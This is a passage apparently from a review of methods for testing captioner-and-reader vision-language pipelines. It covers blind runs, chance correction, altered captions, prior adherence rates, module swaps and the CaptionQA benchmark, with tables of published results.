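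The results are very different when questions are written to require the picture. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, collected 522 questions about what people infer at a glance, such as why someone in a video stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another model marks the answers against fixed criteria. With the images and videos, people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% overall, with 11.7% on video questions and 2.4% on still-image questions.

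Guo, Gu and colleagues ran the blind test three times and found that the model answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly every time. Its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up supporting details. Repeating the test helps because a model that knows an answer should usually give it again, while a lucky guess often doesn't recur. Repetition would not catch a model that always makes the same guess, such as one that says "yellow" for every banana.

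### Correcting for chance and leaked questions

On a test with four options, someone who picks at random gets 25% right. A simple ratio of blind to normal accuracy counts those lucky answers as if they came from the prior. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with a measure called *chance-corrected blind retention*:

ρ = (blind accuracy − c) / (normal accuracy − c)

Here c is the accuracy of random guessing. Each question contributes one divided by its number of options, or zero if it has no options, and c is the average over all questions. The measure applies only when normal accuracy is above chance. A value of 0 means the blind model does no better than chance, and 1 means removing the evidence does not lower accuracy. For one small vision-language model, the simple ratio was almost the same on two benchmarks, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse.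 After correction the values were 0.27 and 0.66, so random guessing explains most of the model's apparent independence from images on BLINK.

The correction also lowers the ratios in *Mirage*. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. The uncorrected ratio is 0.63. With four options per question, the corrected ratio is (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25), or about 0.45. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, which has five options, the correction lowers the ratio from 0.47 to 0.25. Both corrected ratios are well below the headline range of 70% to 80%, though far from zero.

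Lucky guesses among answer options don't fully explain the accuracy that remains without images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* also tested questions without options, taken from a collection used to train vision-language models. On these, the Gemma-3 model kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero on a task designed to require the image.

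Some of what remains after the correction may come from memorised answers. If a test question and its answer were in the reader's training data, the reader can answer without any general knowledge of the world. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that models have learned something about particular tests. A blind run detects a memorised answer if the reader can recall it from the question alone. It can miss an answer that the reader recalls only with the caption, which is conceivable for a question such as "What colour is the jacket?" that fits thousands of pictures.

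Regularities in how people wrote a test's questions can reveal the answers, even if no model has seen the test before. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the images. On separate test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The base model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. A frozen reader is not fine-tuned on such questions, so it could not exploit the regularities as fully.

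*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) separates some of these sources by running each question in four conditions: with the full input, without the image, without the question, and with only the answer options. If a model does well from the options alone, the wrong ones are probably too easy to spot. The same four conditions would suit a text-only pipeline, with the caption in place of the image. If the reader model did well from the caption and options without the question, the captioner may have already answered the question in the caption.

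Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without images. With three models, this removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro and 77.0% of MicroVQA. Chance has a large effect here too. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of questions. With five options, the figure is 49%. Many of the removed questions may therefore be sound ones that some model guessed correctly.

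### What the totals hide

Suppose a reader answers 50 of 100 questions correctly when blind and 65 with captions. It is tempting to say that the prior accounts for 50 of the 65 correct answers and the captions for the other 15. The totals don't support this, because they leave open which questions were right each time. The number that are right in both runs can be anything from 15 to 50:

| Outcome | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
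|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 50 | 15 |
| Right only when blind | 0 | 35 |
| Right only with captions | 15 | 50 |
| Wrong in both runs | 35 | 0 |

With the largest overlap, the captions corrected 15 answers and spoiled none. With the smallest, they corrected 50 and spoiled 35, changing whether the answer was right on 85 of the 100 questions. The difference between the totals therefore shows only that at least 15 outcomes changed, provided the reader would give the same answers again under the same conditions.

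In *Be My Eyes*, DeepSeek-R1 could have answered anywhere from 22.2% to 54.8% of the MMMU questions correctly both blind and in the pipeline. On MathVision, this overlap could be from zero to 42.6%, so the pipeline could have changed nearly every outcome or hardly any and still gained 5.9 points. *Be My Eyes* breaks down its MMMU-Pro results question by question for the captioner alone, GPT-4o with the image, and the pipeline, but it omits the blind answers needed to calculate the overlap.

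Experiments also need to record the answers themselves, not just whether each was right, because a reader can be wrong in both runs for different reasons. It may have repeated its blind answer despite the caption, or the caption may have led it to a new mistake. The *prior adherence rate* separates these cases. It is the share of the reader's wrong blind answers that it repeats once it has the evidence. If the reader gets 50 questions wrong blind and repeats 20 of those answers with captions, the rate is 40%.

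On the 240 MicroVQA questions that survived the B-Clean filter, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 23.2%, while random guessing gives 20%. The remaining questions may be very hard, or the models may have often repeated the answers they gave without the images, which the filter guarantees to be wrong on these questions. A model that always did so would score zero on them, even if it had scored well on the full test. The published accuracies fit either explanation, and the prior adherence rate would help to decide between them.

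Comparing answers is less informative for questions the reader gets right in both runs, because a correct blind guess does not prove that it ignored the caption when it had one. With PICa's silver fridge, for example, the reader could guess the answer in the blind run and base the same answer on the caption in the other.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty with end-to-end models in *Mirage Probes* and concluded that the output alone cannot show whether an answer relies on the image. As a working rule, they counted a response as independent of the image if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as dependent if the model, without the image, responded that it could not answer. They called a case ambiguous if the model answered confidently without the image but changed its answer or wording when the image was present, because the image might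 have informed the new response or merely triggered a different guess.

They then trained simple classifiers to tell the first two groups apart from the internal activations of two open models. On pairs of rephrased questions about the same image, where chance is 50%, a basic classifier was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. A type that compared the two members of a pair directly reached 71% to 97%. The models' internal states therefore differ between the groups. But the labels come from the working rule, so the classifiers' accuracy does not prove that the model made no use of the image in the first group. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave that causal question to later work.

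If a developer can obtain the reader's probabilities, a blind run can show how probable the reader considers an answer without the caption. A reader might give "silver" a probability of 60% when blind and 99% with the caption. Both runs would count as correct, but the caption would have removed nearly all of the uncertainty. If the probability were already 99% when blind, the caption could hardly raise it, so a similar result with the caption could mean either that the reader ignored it or that it matched what the reader already predicted. Telling these apart requires a caption that gives the refrigerator a different colour.

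## Experiments that alter the caption

Changing the colour of the silver refrigerator in PICa's caption tests the reader more directly than removing the caption does. A blind run removes the whole caption, so the reader may guess differently or decline to answer simply because it has no description. An altered caption changes one fact and keeps the question, the reader and the rest of the text the same, so any change in the answer must come from the altered words or from sampling randomness.

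If the caption mentions a red refrigerator and GPT-3 answers "red", it has followed the caption over its prior. If it still answers "silver", it has followed its prior. Neither result shows what happened in the original run, where the caption and the prior agreed and either alone could have produced the answer. But if GPT-3 answers "red", it would probably have followed whatever colour the captioner wrote, and the stronger reading of the claim requires that dependence.

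An experimenter can write a false detail into the caption, swap in the caption of another image, or choose an image of something unusual and describe it accurately. Few published studies do any of this with a frozen captioner and reader. The closest study tests planners for household robots. Most of the other evidence comes from text-only question answering and end-to-end models.

### Scene lists with missing objects

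In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) altered the text that a planner receives about its surroundings. In the pipeline they studied, a perception module turns the camera's view into a list of objects, each with its current state and the states it could take. A language model reads the list and a task, such as putting soap into the washing machine, and writes the goals in a formal notation for other programs to carry out.

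They kept the task fixed and changed the list in three ways. They removed an object the task needs, replaced the objects' names with synonyms, or exchanged the whole list for one from an unrelated scene. Then they checked whether the planner's goals still mentioned the missing objects or the original names. These are the percentages of checks in which they did, for five of the readers in a simulated home called VirtualHome:

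| Reader | Object removed | Names replaced | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 7.8 | 61.9 |

When the lists were unaltered, at most 2.1% of the objects these readers named were missing from the list. This is a different measure, but it suggests that the readers appear faithful to the list mainly because it usually contains the objects they would have named anyway.

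The missing objects may come from the task instruction, which often names them, as well as from the prior. A reader told to "place the books into the carton" may write "book" because the instruction contains the word. If this were the whole explanation, the rates should be highest where tasks name their objects, but they were lower in BEHAVIOR, a second simulator whose tasks are mostly direct orders to move a named object. There GPT-4o mentioned removed objects in 10.7% of checks and objects from the replaced scene in 9.9%. VirtualHome's tasks leave more to inference, as when "writing an email" implies a computer and a keyboard without naming either. The difference is consistent with a reader that fills gaps from its prior, but the simulators differ in other ways too. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report a run with no list, which would show what each reader names from the instruction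 alone.

Individual cases show that a model can follow part of an altered list and not the rest. When both the soap and the washing machine were removed, models tended to put back the washing machine but not the soap. When "pail" replaced "bucket", one model wrote "bucket" in one goal and "pail" in the next. That inconsistency would make a robot's program fail, even though the two words mean the same thing.

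A model can also produce a bad plan while using only objects from the list it was given. When one model was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene that contained only a bathroom and a shower, it turned on the shower. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model to refuse such tasks outright, and it did so inconsistently.

### Readers given text that contradicts what they know

Researchers have studied the same conflict for longer in question answering, where a written passage takes the place of the caption. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type and found that question-answering models often still gave the original answer. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that large language models usually followed a passage that contradicted what they had learned, provided it was coherent and the only evidence. When the prompt also included a passage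 that agreed with what the model had learned, the model tended to follow that one.

ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered facts in passages, such as drug doses and Olympic records, with errors ranging from slight to absurd. The six models tested replaced a correct answer with the passage's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their original answer.

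That pattern roughly follows Bayes' rule, under which a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. But a language model can learn who won a race during training, while it can only have expectations about a refrigerator in a photograph. It therefore has less basis for rejecting a caption than a passage about a well-known fact, so ClashEval's rates don't carry over directly to captions.

In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used text much more like a caption. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of scenes that defy common sense, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and kept 302 after checking them by hand. Models then marked two statements about each scene as true or false, one matching the description and one matching the real world. They prompted the models to forget common sense and follow the description. A model passed only if it marked both statements correctly,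 so random guessing would pass a quarter of the time and always answering "true" would never pass.

Four old text-only models, explicitly told to follow the text, passed on 40.7%, 69.2%, 74.2% and 77.8% of the scenes. A fifth scored zero, but it also scored zero on ordinary common-sense statements, so it probably couldn't do this kind of task at all. GPT-4o, which received the picture as well as the description, passed on 97.0%, which suggests that stronger models have much less trouble. But an ordinary pipeline doesn't tell its reader to forget common sense, and without that instruction a strong reader may rely less on the caption.

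Small changes to the question can also weaken the prior. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a model fills in a blank about a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom. When the sentence described a woman "holding up" the mushroom to the girl's blank, the prior probability of "nose" was 0.998, and the model answered "nose". When the wording changed to "in front of her", that probability fell to 0.148 and the model answered "face", although the image was the same. This is one of ten chosen examples, so it shows that the effect exists but doesn't establish how common it is. An altered-caption test therefore has to keep the question's wording identical across runs.

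### False text beside a real image

An end-to-end model, unlike a text-only reader, can check a caption against the image, but it may follow a false caption anyway. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that added a caption containing either the right answer or a wrong one to the prompt. Correct captions raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, although the image was available throughout. Adding a disclaimer to a correct caption reduced its benefit, so these models respond to how the prompt presents a caption as well as to its content. The experiment also included a dummy caption, "This is an image.", to check whether extra text has an effect regardless of its content, and tests of caption pipelines need a similar control.

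In both models tested in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), changing the written part of the reasoning affected accuracy much more than changing the visual part. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which tests a model that plans movement, the effect of changing the text varied greatly with the task. Replacing the model's written reasoning with a fixed text cut its score on a navigation task from 72.14% to 11.84%, but raised its average error in predicting a path only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

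When the text and the image conflict in these experiments, the model often follows the text. In a text-only pipeline, only the reader model's prior can conflict with the caption, so the results suggest that readers will usually follow a caption but can't show how often. The method in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) would suit a direct test. Its altered captions for scientific figures stay about 70% correct, contain two or three false claims about secondary details, and give wrong numbers that are 20% to 40% off. Varying the size of the numerical errors would show how implausible a caption has to be before a reader rejects it.

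### ViSiP-Bench

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang et al., 2026) presents the most developed measurement of how often evidence changes a model's answer. Its test, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about pictures of rare but real things, such as a square watermelon. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Most models answered 114 when asked what the boy wrote.

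Each model answers every question twice, first without the picture (the *blank condition*) and then with it. The prompt is the same both times, with the question, four options and a request for a best guess if no picture is visible. The answer in the blank condition shows the model's own prior. Ma and colleagues found that agreement between models in this condition was below 80%, whereas earlier tests had assumed that all models have the same prior.

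The first of the two main measures is the prior adherence rate, defined here as the share of the wrong answers a model gives without the picture that it repeats when shown the picture.

The second measure, *visual information gain*, compares the probability of the correct answer without the picture, p_B, and with it, p_V:

visual information gain = ln(p_V / (1 − p_V)) − ln(p_B / (1 − p_B))

Each term is the logarithm of the odds, and the published version adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the picture raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 40%, the gain is −0.41 − (−3.89), or about 3.5. The model may still give its old answer, because that option can have a probability above 40%. Although the adherence rate would count this as a repeat, the gain would show that the picture had a large influence. Calculating the gain requires the model's probabilities, so Ma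 and colleagues report it only for open models.

They tested 24 models. This table gives six of them, with percentages of the questions each got wrong in the blank condition. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two:

| Model | Repeated its blank answer | Correct with the picture | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6 | 68.0 | 3.4 |
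| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0 | 54.9 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest adherence rate, but about 87% of its remaining errors repeated the answer it had given in the blank condition. The questions make such errors more likely because their designers chose pictures that contradict the usual expectation. In the blank condition, GPT-5.5 answered 39 of the 4,500 questions correctly, while random guessing would get about 1,125 right.

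When a model repeats its answer, it may have detected the unusual detail and rejected it, or it may have missed the detail and given the expected answer. Lee and colleagues tried to exclude the second possibility by first checking that the model recognised an object in the picture, but a model can recognise the Statue of Liberty and still miss the sword.

Adherence improved with scale in Ma and colleagues' results, although they write that it does not. In all six families of open models, the largest model had a much lower rate than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell from 51.5% with 2 billion parameters to 30.0% with 38 billion. The only increase in size that brought no improvement was in InternVL3, where the rate stayed at about 37% between 38 and 78 billion parameters. They also found that larger models had more questions with a very high visual information gain, but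 the share with a low gain did not shrink to match and in some families grew.

Adherence was highest on questions about science and mathematics and generally lowest on those about physical properties. The exact category figures are less reliable, because no single set of category sizes makes them average to every model's overall rate.

Asking a model to reason step by step made things worse, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's adherence rate from 42.7% to 47.7%. An instruction to concentrate on the image lowered the rate only to 40.6%, while fine-tuning the model on sentences about rare but real situations lowered it to 35.1%. The model made more use of pictures after this fine-tuning, even though the training material was text, which is good evidence that its expectations had been part of the problem. The number of questions it answered correctly without the picture rose only slightly, from 147 to 154.

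### Using the adherence rate with captions

The same measure works for a text-only pipeline if the caption replaces the picture. Suppose a reader answers 200 questions without captions and gets 90 wrong. With captions, it gives the same wrong answer to 27 of those 90, so its prior adherence rate is 27/90, or 30%. The other 63 answers changed, though some may still be wrong. The rate excludes the 110 questions the reader got right without captions.

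Some of the 27 repeats may be the captioner's fault. If a caption leaves out the needed fact, the reader has no reason to change its answer. The necessary control is for someone who can see the image to check whether each caption states that fact correctly. Suppose 60 of the 90 captions do:

| Caption | Questions wrong blind | Answer repeated | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the needed fact | 60 | 9 | 15% |
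| Omits it or gets it wrong | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 90 | 27 | 30% |

In this example, two thirds of the repeats come from poor captions, and the reader fails to use good evidence 15% of the time.

Existing experiments suggest that better captions can improve results substantially. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) collected 500 images that defy common sense, such as Einstein holding a smartphone, and used a version of GPT-3 to explain from a caption what was odd about each. People accepted 33% of its explanations when a model had written the captions and 68% when people had written them. The same version of GPT-3 was used in both cases, so the gain of 35 percentage points came from the captions. People accepted 95% of human explanations, and the captions may not explain the remaining gap.

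Another way to apply the control is to rerun the reader with a human-written caption, as *Lost in Perception* (2026) does for physics and geometry questions. If the reader drops its blind answer, the original caption was probably inadequate, but if it repeats that answer, the reader is the more likely cause.

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use descriptions written by stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna, instead of expensive human captions. When an end-to-end model gets a question wrong, they give it one of these descriptions. If it now answers correctly, they count the error as one that better perception can fix. The describing model doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the description to the answer.

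The scoring is lenient, however. The model tries each description with and without the image, and one success in four attempts is enough. Four independent random guesses among four options would include a correct one 68% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the effect of luck is smaller, but caption experiments that use this method should allow only one attempt or repeat the test with an irrelevant description for comparison.

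### When a reader overrides its caption

If the caption mentions a green banana and the reader answers "yellow", the reader may have corrected a captioning error, as VISTA's reader sometimes does, or it may have ignored a true but unusual fact. Captioners do make mistakes, and some even mention objects that are not in the image. The caption's words are the same in both cases. Other details in the caption may help, such as a mention that the fruit is unripe, but only someone with the image can tell which case it is.

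Accuracy does not separate a reader that makes good corrections from one that ignores captions. Take 100 invented questions with two options each, where the caption always contradicts the reader's blind answer. The caption is wrong on 70 of them and right on 30:

| Reader | Overrides a wrong caption | Overrides a correct caption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its blind answer | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% |
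| Weighs the caption | 50 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% |

The two readers have the same score, but captions decide 40 of the second reader's answers and never affect the first's. The second reader would therefore outscore the first on a test with better captions and fall behind it on one with worse captions. Reporting the override rate separately for correct and incorrect captions, as in the two middle columns, distinguishes the two readers on any test.

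A reader model's accuracy does not always show whether a description contained the evidence it needed. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether 979 model-written descriptions contained enough information to answer a question. A text-only reader with 14 billion parameters then answered from each description. It was right in 44 of the 339 cases where most of the judges found the text insufficient, and wrong in 90 of the 640 where they found it sufficient. The correct answers from insufficient text may have come from the reader's prior, luck or clues that the judges missed. The wrong answers from sufficient text may reflect faulty reasoning, or the reader may have disregarded what the text stated. Wang and colleagues did not test the reader without the descriptions, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

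When the reader corrects a captioner's mistake, the pipeline becomes more accurate but no easier to inspect. If the caption mentions a green banana and the reader answers "yellow", the log does not contain the reason for that answer, whether or not the banana is yellow.

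## Experiments that exchange the captioner or the reader

Experimenters can replace one frozen module without retraining the other, so they can test how much each affects accuracy. They change the captioner while keeping the reader and the questions fixed, measure the change in accuracy, and then do the same with the reader. A better captioner should help more than a better reader if the answers depend mainly on what the captions contain, and less if they depend mainly on the reader's own knowledge and reasoning.

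The smallest complete experiment tests two captioners and two readers in all four combinations. Replacing only one module can give misleading results, because a strong reader may get more out of a detailed caption than a weak reader does.

### Two captioners and two readers

*Be My Eyes* includes all four combinations for two readers, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and two captioners, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, both fine-tuned on the same conversations. These are the accuracies in per cent on MathVision, the test of competition mathematics:

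| Reader | Blind | With Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 50.6 |

Replacing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader raises accuracy by 15.7 points with one captioner and 17.7 with the other. Replacing the captioner raises it by 0.1 points with GPT-4 and 2.1 with DeepSeek-R1. On this test, the choice of reader affects accuracy far more than the choice of captioner. But DeepSeek-R1 leads by 13.8 points even when neither reader receives captions, so most of its advantage does not come from the captions.

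The results differ on MathVista, which has more charts and diagrams. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as captioner, GPT-4 scores 68.3% and DeepSeek-R1 72.7%; with InternVL3-8B, they score 70.7% and 73.1%. Captions raise both readers' scores by more than 35 points. GPT-4, the weaker reader, gains slightly more, so DeepSeek-R1's lead shrinks from 6.2 points without captions to 4.4 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions and 2.4 with InternVL3-8B's.

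The table gives DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4, in percentage points, on all four tests:

| Test | Both blind | With Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 5.9 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 7.4 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| MathVista | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| MathVision | 13.8 | 15.7 | 17.7 |

On MMMU, the effect of the captioner depends on the reader. Changing the captioner from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to InternVL3-8B raises DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.3 points but lowers GPT-4's by 1.9. InternVL3-8B scores higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when each model answers alone (60.1% against 54.0%). Either one model's captions suit one reader better, or differences of this size are partly due to chance.

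Replacing the captioner was also a smaller change than replacing the reader. The two captioners are similar models of similar size, and as released they score 27.4% and 29.2% on MathVision by themselves, while the two readers differ much more. A very poor captioner would have lowered the scores further, so the results support conclusions only about these four models.

A second complication is that the captioner and reader exchange messages over several turns, so replacing the reader also changes the questions and captions. This probably matters little for GPT-4. When the captioner was limited to one response, the score fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the test. There is no such comparison for DeepSeek-R1. An experimenter can hold the captions fixed by saving the text from one run and giving it unchanged to both readers.

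### What a better reader brings

Exchanging readers does not show whether the better one has more knowledge, reasons better or makes more assumptions. For example, a caption might describe a triangle with two labelled sides, and the question might ask for the third. One reader might succeed because it has learned the right theorem, and another because it makes no mistakes in the calculation. A third might assume a right angle because triangles in exam questions often have one, although the caption does not mention it. All three would raise the score on an ordinary test, but in the third case a person could not work out the answer from the caption.

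Subtracting the blind lead helps only in part. On the medical questions of MMMU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1 led GPT-4 by 3.8 points blind and by 8.3 with captions from Lingshu-7B, a model specialised in medical images. More than half of the lead appeared only with captions, so better blind guessing cannot account for all of it. The rest could still come from assumptions that only a caption triggers. For example, given a caption that mentions a shadow on a lung, a reader may assume the disease that most often causes one.

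An early study did keep the captions fixed while it changed the reader. Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2021), in *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models*, gave a single machine-written sentence per image to five versions of T5, a text-only language model. This was not a frozen pipeline, because they fine-tuned every reader on about 9,000 questions from OK-VQA, the dataset whose questions need outside knowledge. The scores rose steadily with size:

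| Parameters in the reader | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 29.2 |
| 220 million | 36.1 |
| 770 million | 40.8 |
| 3 billion | 44.0 |
| 11 billion | 47.9 |

The captions were the same throughout, so the gain of 18.7 points came from the readers. Salaberria and colleagues found that captions often omitted what the question was about, and concluded that the language model's better inference made up for the loss. One caption did not specify whether some meat was steamed, fried or grilled, and another left out the fruit in a drink. Without these details, the reader got both questions wrong.

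They also trained a small reader without captions. It scored 21.2, compared with 32.5 for a reader of the same size with captions, so about two thirds of the score did not require a description of the image. A frozen reader, which lacks that training, might do worse. They did not test the larger readers without captions, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 47.9 would have occurred anyway.

Replacing the machine-written captions with human ones barely changed the small reader's score, which fell slightly to 32.3. This does not prove that the machine captions were complete, because the people who wrote the human captions also described each picture in a sentence without having seen the questions.

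Captions were less useful when the questions concerned the picture itself. On VQA 2.0 (also called VQAv2), the small reader with captions scored 59.6, while a model of almost the same size that used image features scored 65.8. On OK-VQA, after extra training, the caption reader scored 36.0 and the image-feature model 35.7, but on 38.7% of the test questions exactly one of them was right. Combining their predictions raised the score to 38.6, which suggests that each used information the other lacked.

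### One reader, many captioners

Researchers usually compare captioners by giving their descriptions to the same text-only reader, so that differences in accuracy reflect differences between the descriptions. *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) set out the procedure that many later studies follow. Changing the reader while keeping the captioner fixed shows whether weak reasoning was limiting the system's accuracy.

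They used GPT-3.5 as the fixed reader and MMStar, the set of questions that people had checked for dependence on the image. Each captioner worked under two instructions. A *generic* instruction asked for a description of the basic elements of the image. A *query-specific* one added a request for details relevant to the question, which the reader wrote after receiving the question without the image. If the reader declined to answer, that counted as a failure of the captioner. These are four of the results, in per cent:

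| Captioner | Generic instruction | Query-specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34-billion-parameter language model | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7-billion-parameter language model (Mistral) | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 34.3 | 38.1 |

The models are old, but two findings help show how much each module contributes. The two LLaVA-NeXT captioners gave similar results although one had a language model almost five times as large, so a larger language model inside the captioner added little to its descriptions. Most small vision-language models did better when they only described the image and GPT-3.5 answered the question than when they answered it themselves, so their descriptions contained more information than they could use.

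Qiao and colleagues state that with the reader and instructions fixed, accuracy depends solely on the quality of the description. This is reasonable for the difference between two captioners' scores, but not for the scores themselves. The reader can guess some answers correctly from prior knowledge whichever captioner is used, and a reader that often declines to answer lowers every score. The ranking of captioners could also change if some mention exactly the facts that the reader would have guessed anyway.

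In their test with GPT-4o as both captioner and reader, the model scored 61% when it answered from its own description of the image and 61.6% when it answered directly from the image, which shows that a caption can lose little under good conditions. With GPT-3.5 as the reader, the best score was 54.5%. The GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 results are not fully comparable, because the GPT-4o test replaced missing answers with random choices and the GPT-3.5 test counted them as wrong.

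### CaptionQA

A plain captioner has to describe an image without knowing what will be asked about it, which is harder than writing a description for one known question. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such captions can replace the image, using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. With about 50 questions per image, a caption cannot do well by covering only one or two obvious facts.

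The questions follow a taxonomy of the information that a later program might need. It covers ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages, and scenes for robots and other embodied systems. Language models drafted the taxonomy, and experts revised it into 25 categories with 69 subcategories. The categories for photographs are the presence of objects, their attributes, spatial relations, actions, the scene as a whole, and hallucination (false content). Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each image and subcategory.

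Yang and colleagues filtered out questions that a language model could answer without the image. They had Qwen2.5-72B try each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and discarded those it answered correctly at a rate above a threshold set slightly higher than chance. The same model later served as the reader, which is sensible because the filter removes the questions that this particular reader can guess. Another reader might still guess some of the remaining questions.

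During the test, the reader receives the caption and one question. Questions that cannot be settled with yes or no have an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption." A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Choosing the extra option earns

1/K + 0.05

where K is the number of ordinary options. With four options that comes to 0.30, a little more than the 0.25 that random guessing would earn on average. The rule penalises a captioner more for a false statement that leads to a wrong answer than for leaving the fact out.

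In a blind run with no caption, the reader chose "cannot answer" 92.6% of the time and otherwise gave an ordinary answer. Abstaining is harder with a real caption, because the reader can guess from the scene it describes. Yang and colleagues accept this and treat the caption and the reader as a single system. They note that a correct answer may mean the reader used its own knowledge to fill a gap in the caption.

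The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reader answered from a model's caption instead of the model answering from the image. The captioners received the instruction "Describe this image in detail."

| Captioner | Photographs | Documents | Shopping | Embodied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
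| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

A model's skill with images does not predict the quality of its captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the reader answered from their captions. (The introduction to the paper gives this pair a difference of up to 32 points, which the detailed results assign to GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.)

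The gaps reflect a change of reader as well as the switch from image to caption, because each model answers from the image itself while Qwen2.5-72B answers from the caption. Qwen2.5-72B is a stronger reader than a small model such as LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so the gap for that model may understate what the caption lost. GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% with the images is partly a result of how the questions were made. GPT-5 helped write and check them, and a question passed without human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the expected answer.

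Yang and colleagues also gave the same pool of captions to four readers. On CaptionQA, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy of 69.0% was only slightly below GPT-5's, whereas on MathVision, changing the reader shifted the score by about 16 points or more. CaptionQA's questions are mostly about facts that a caption either states or omits, such as the colour of a dress, and a moderately good reader can find a fact that is stated. MathVision's competition problems require a long calculation after the reader has the facts. Which module matters more therefore depends on the questions as much as on the pipeline.

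### What captions leave out

A lower score can mean that the caption omitted a fact or that it led to a wrong answer. The published CaptionQA figures allow a rough division. Each "cannot answer" adds about 0.30 to the score and nothing to the accuracy, so dividing the difference between the two by 0.30 gives the approximate share of questions the reader declined. For photographs this gives:

| Captioner | Correct | Declined (estimate) | Wrong (estimate) |
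|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 58% | 29% | 13% |

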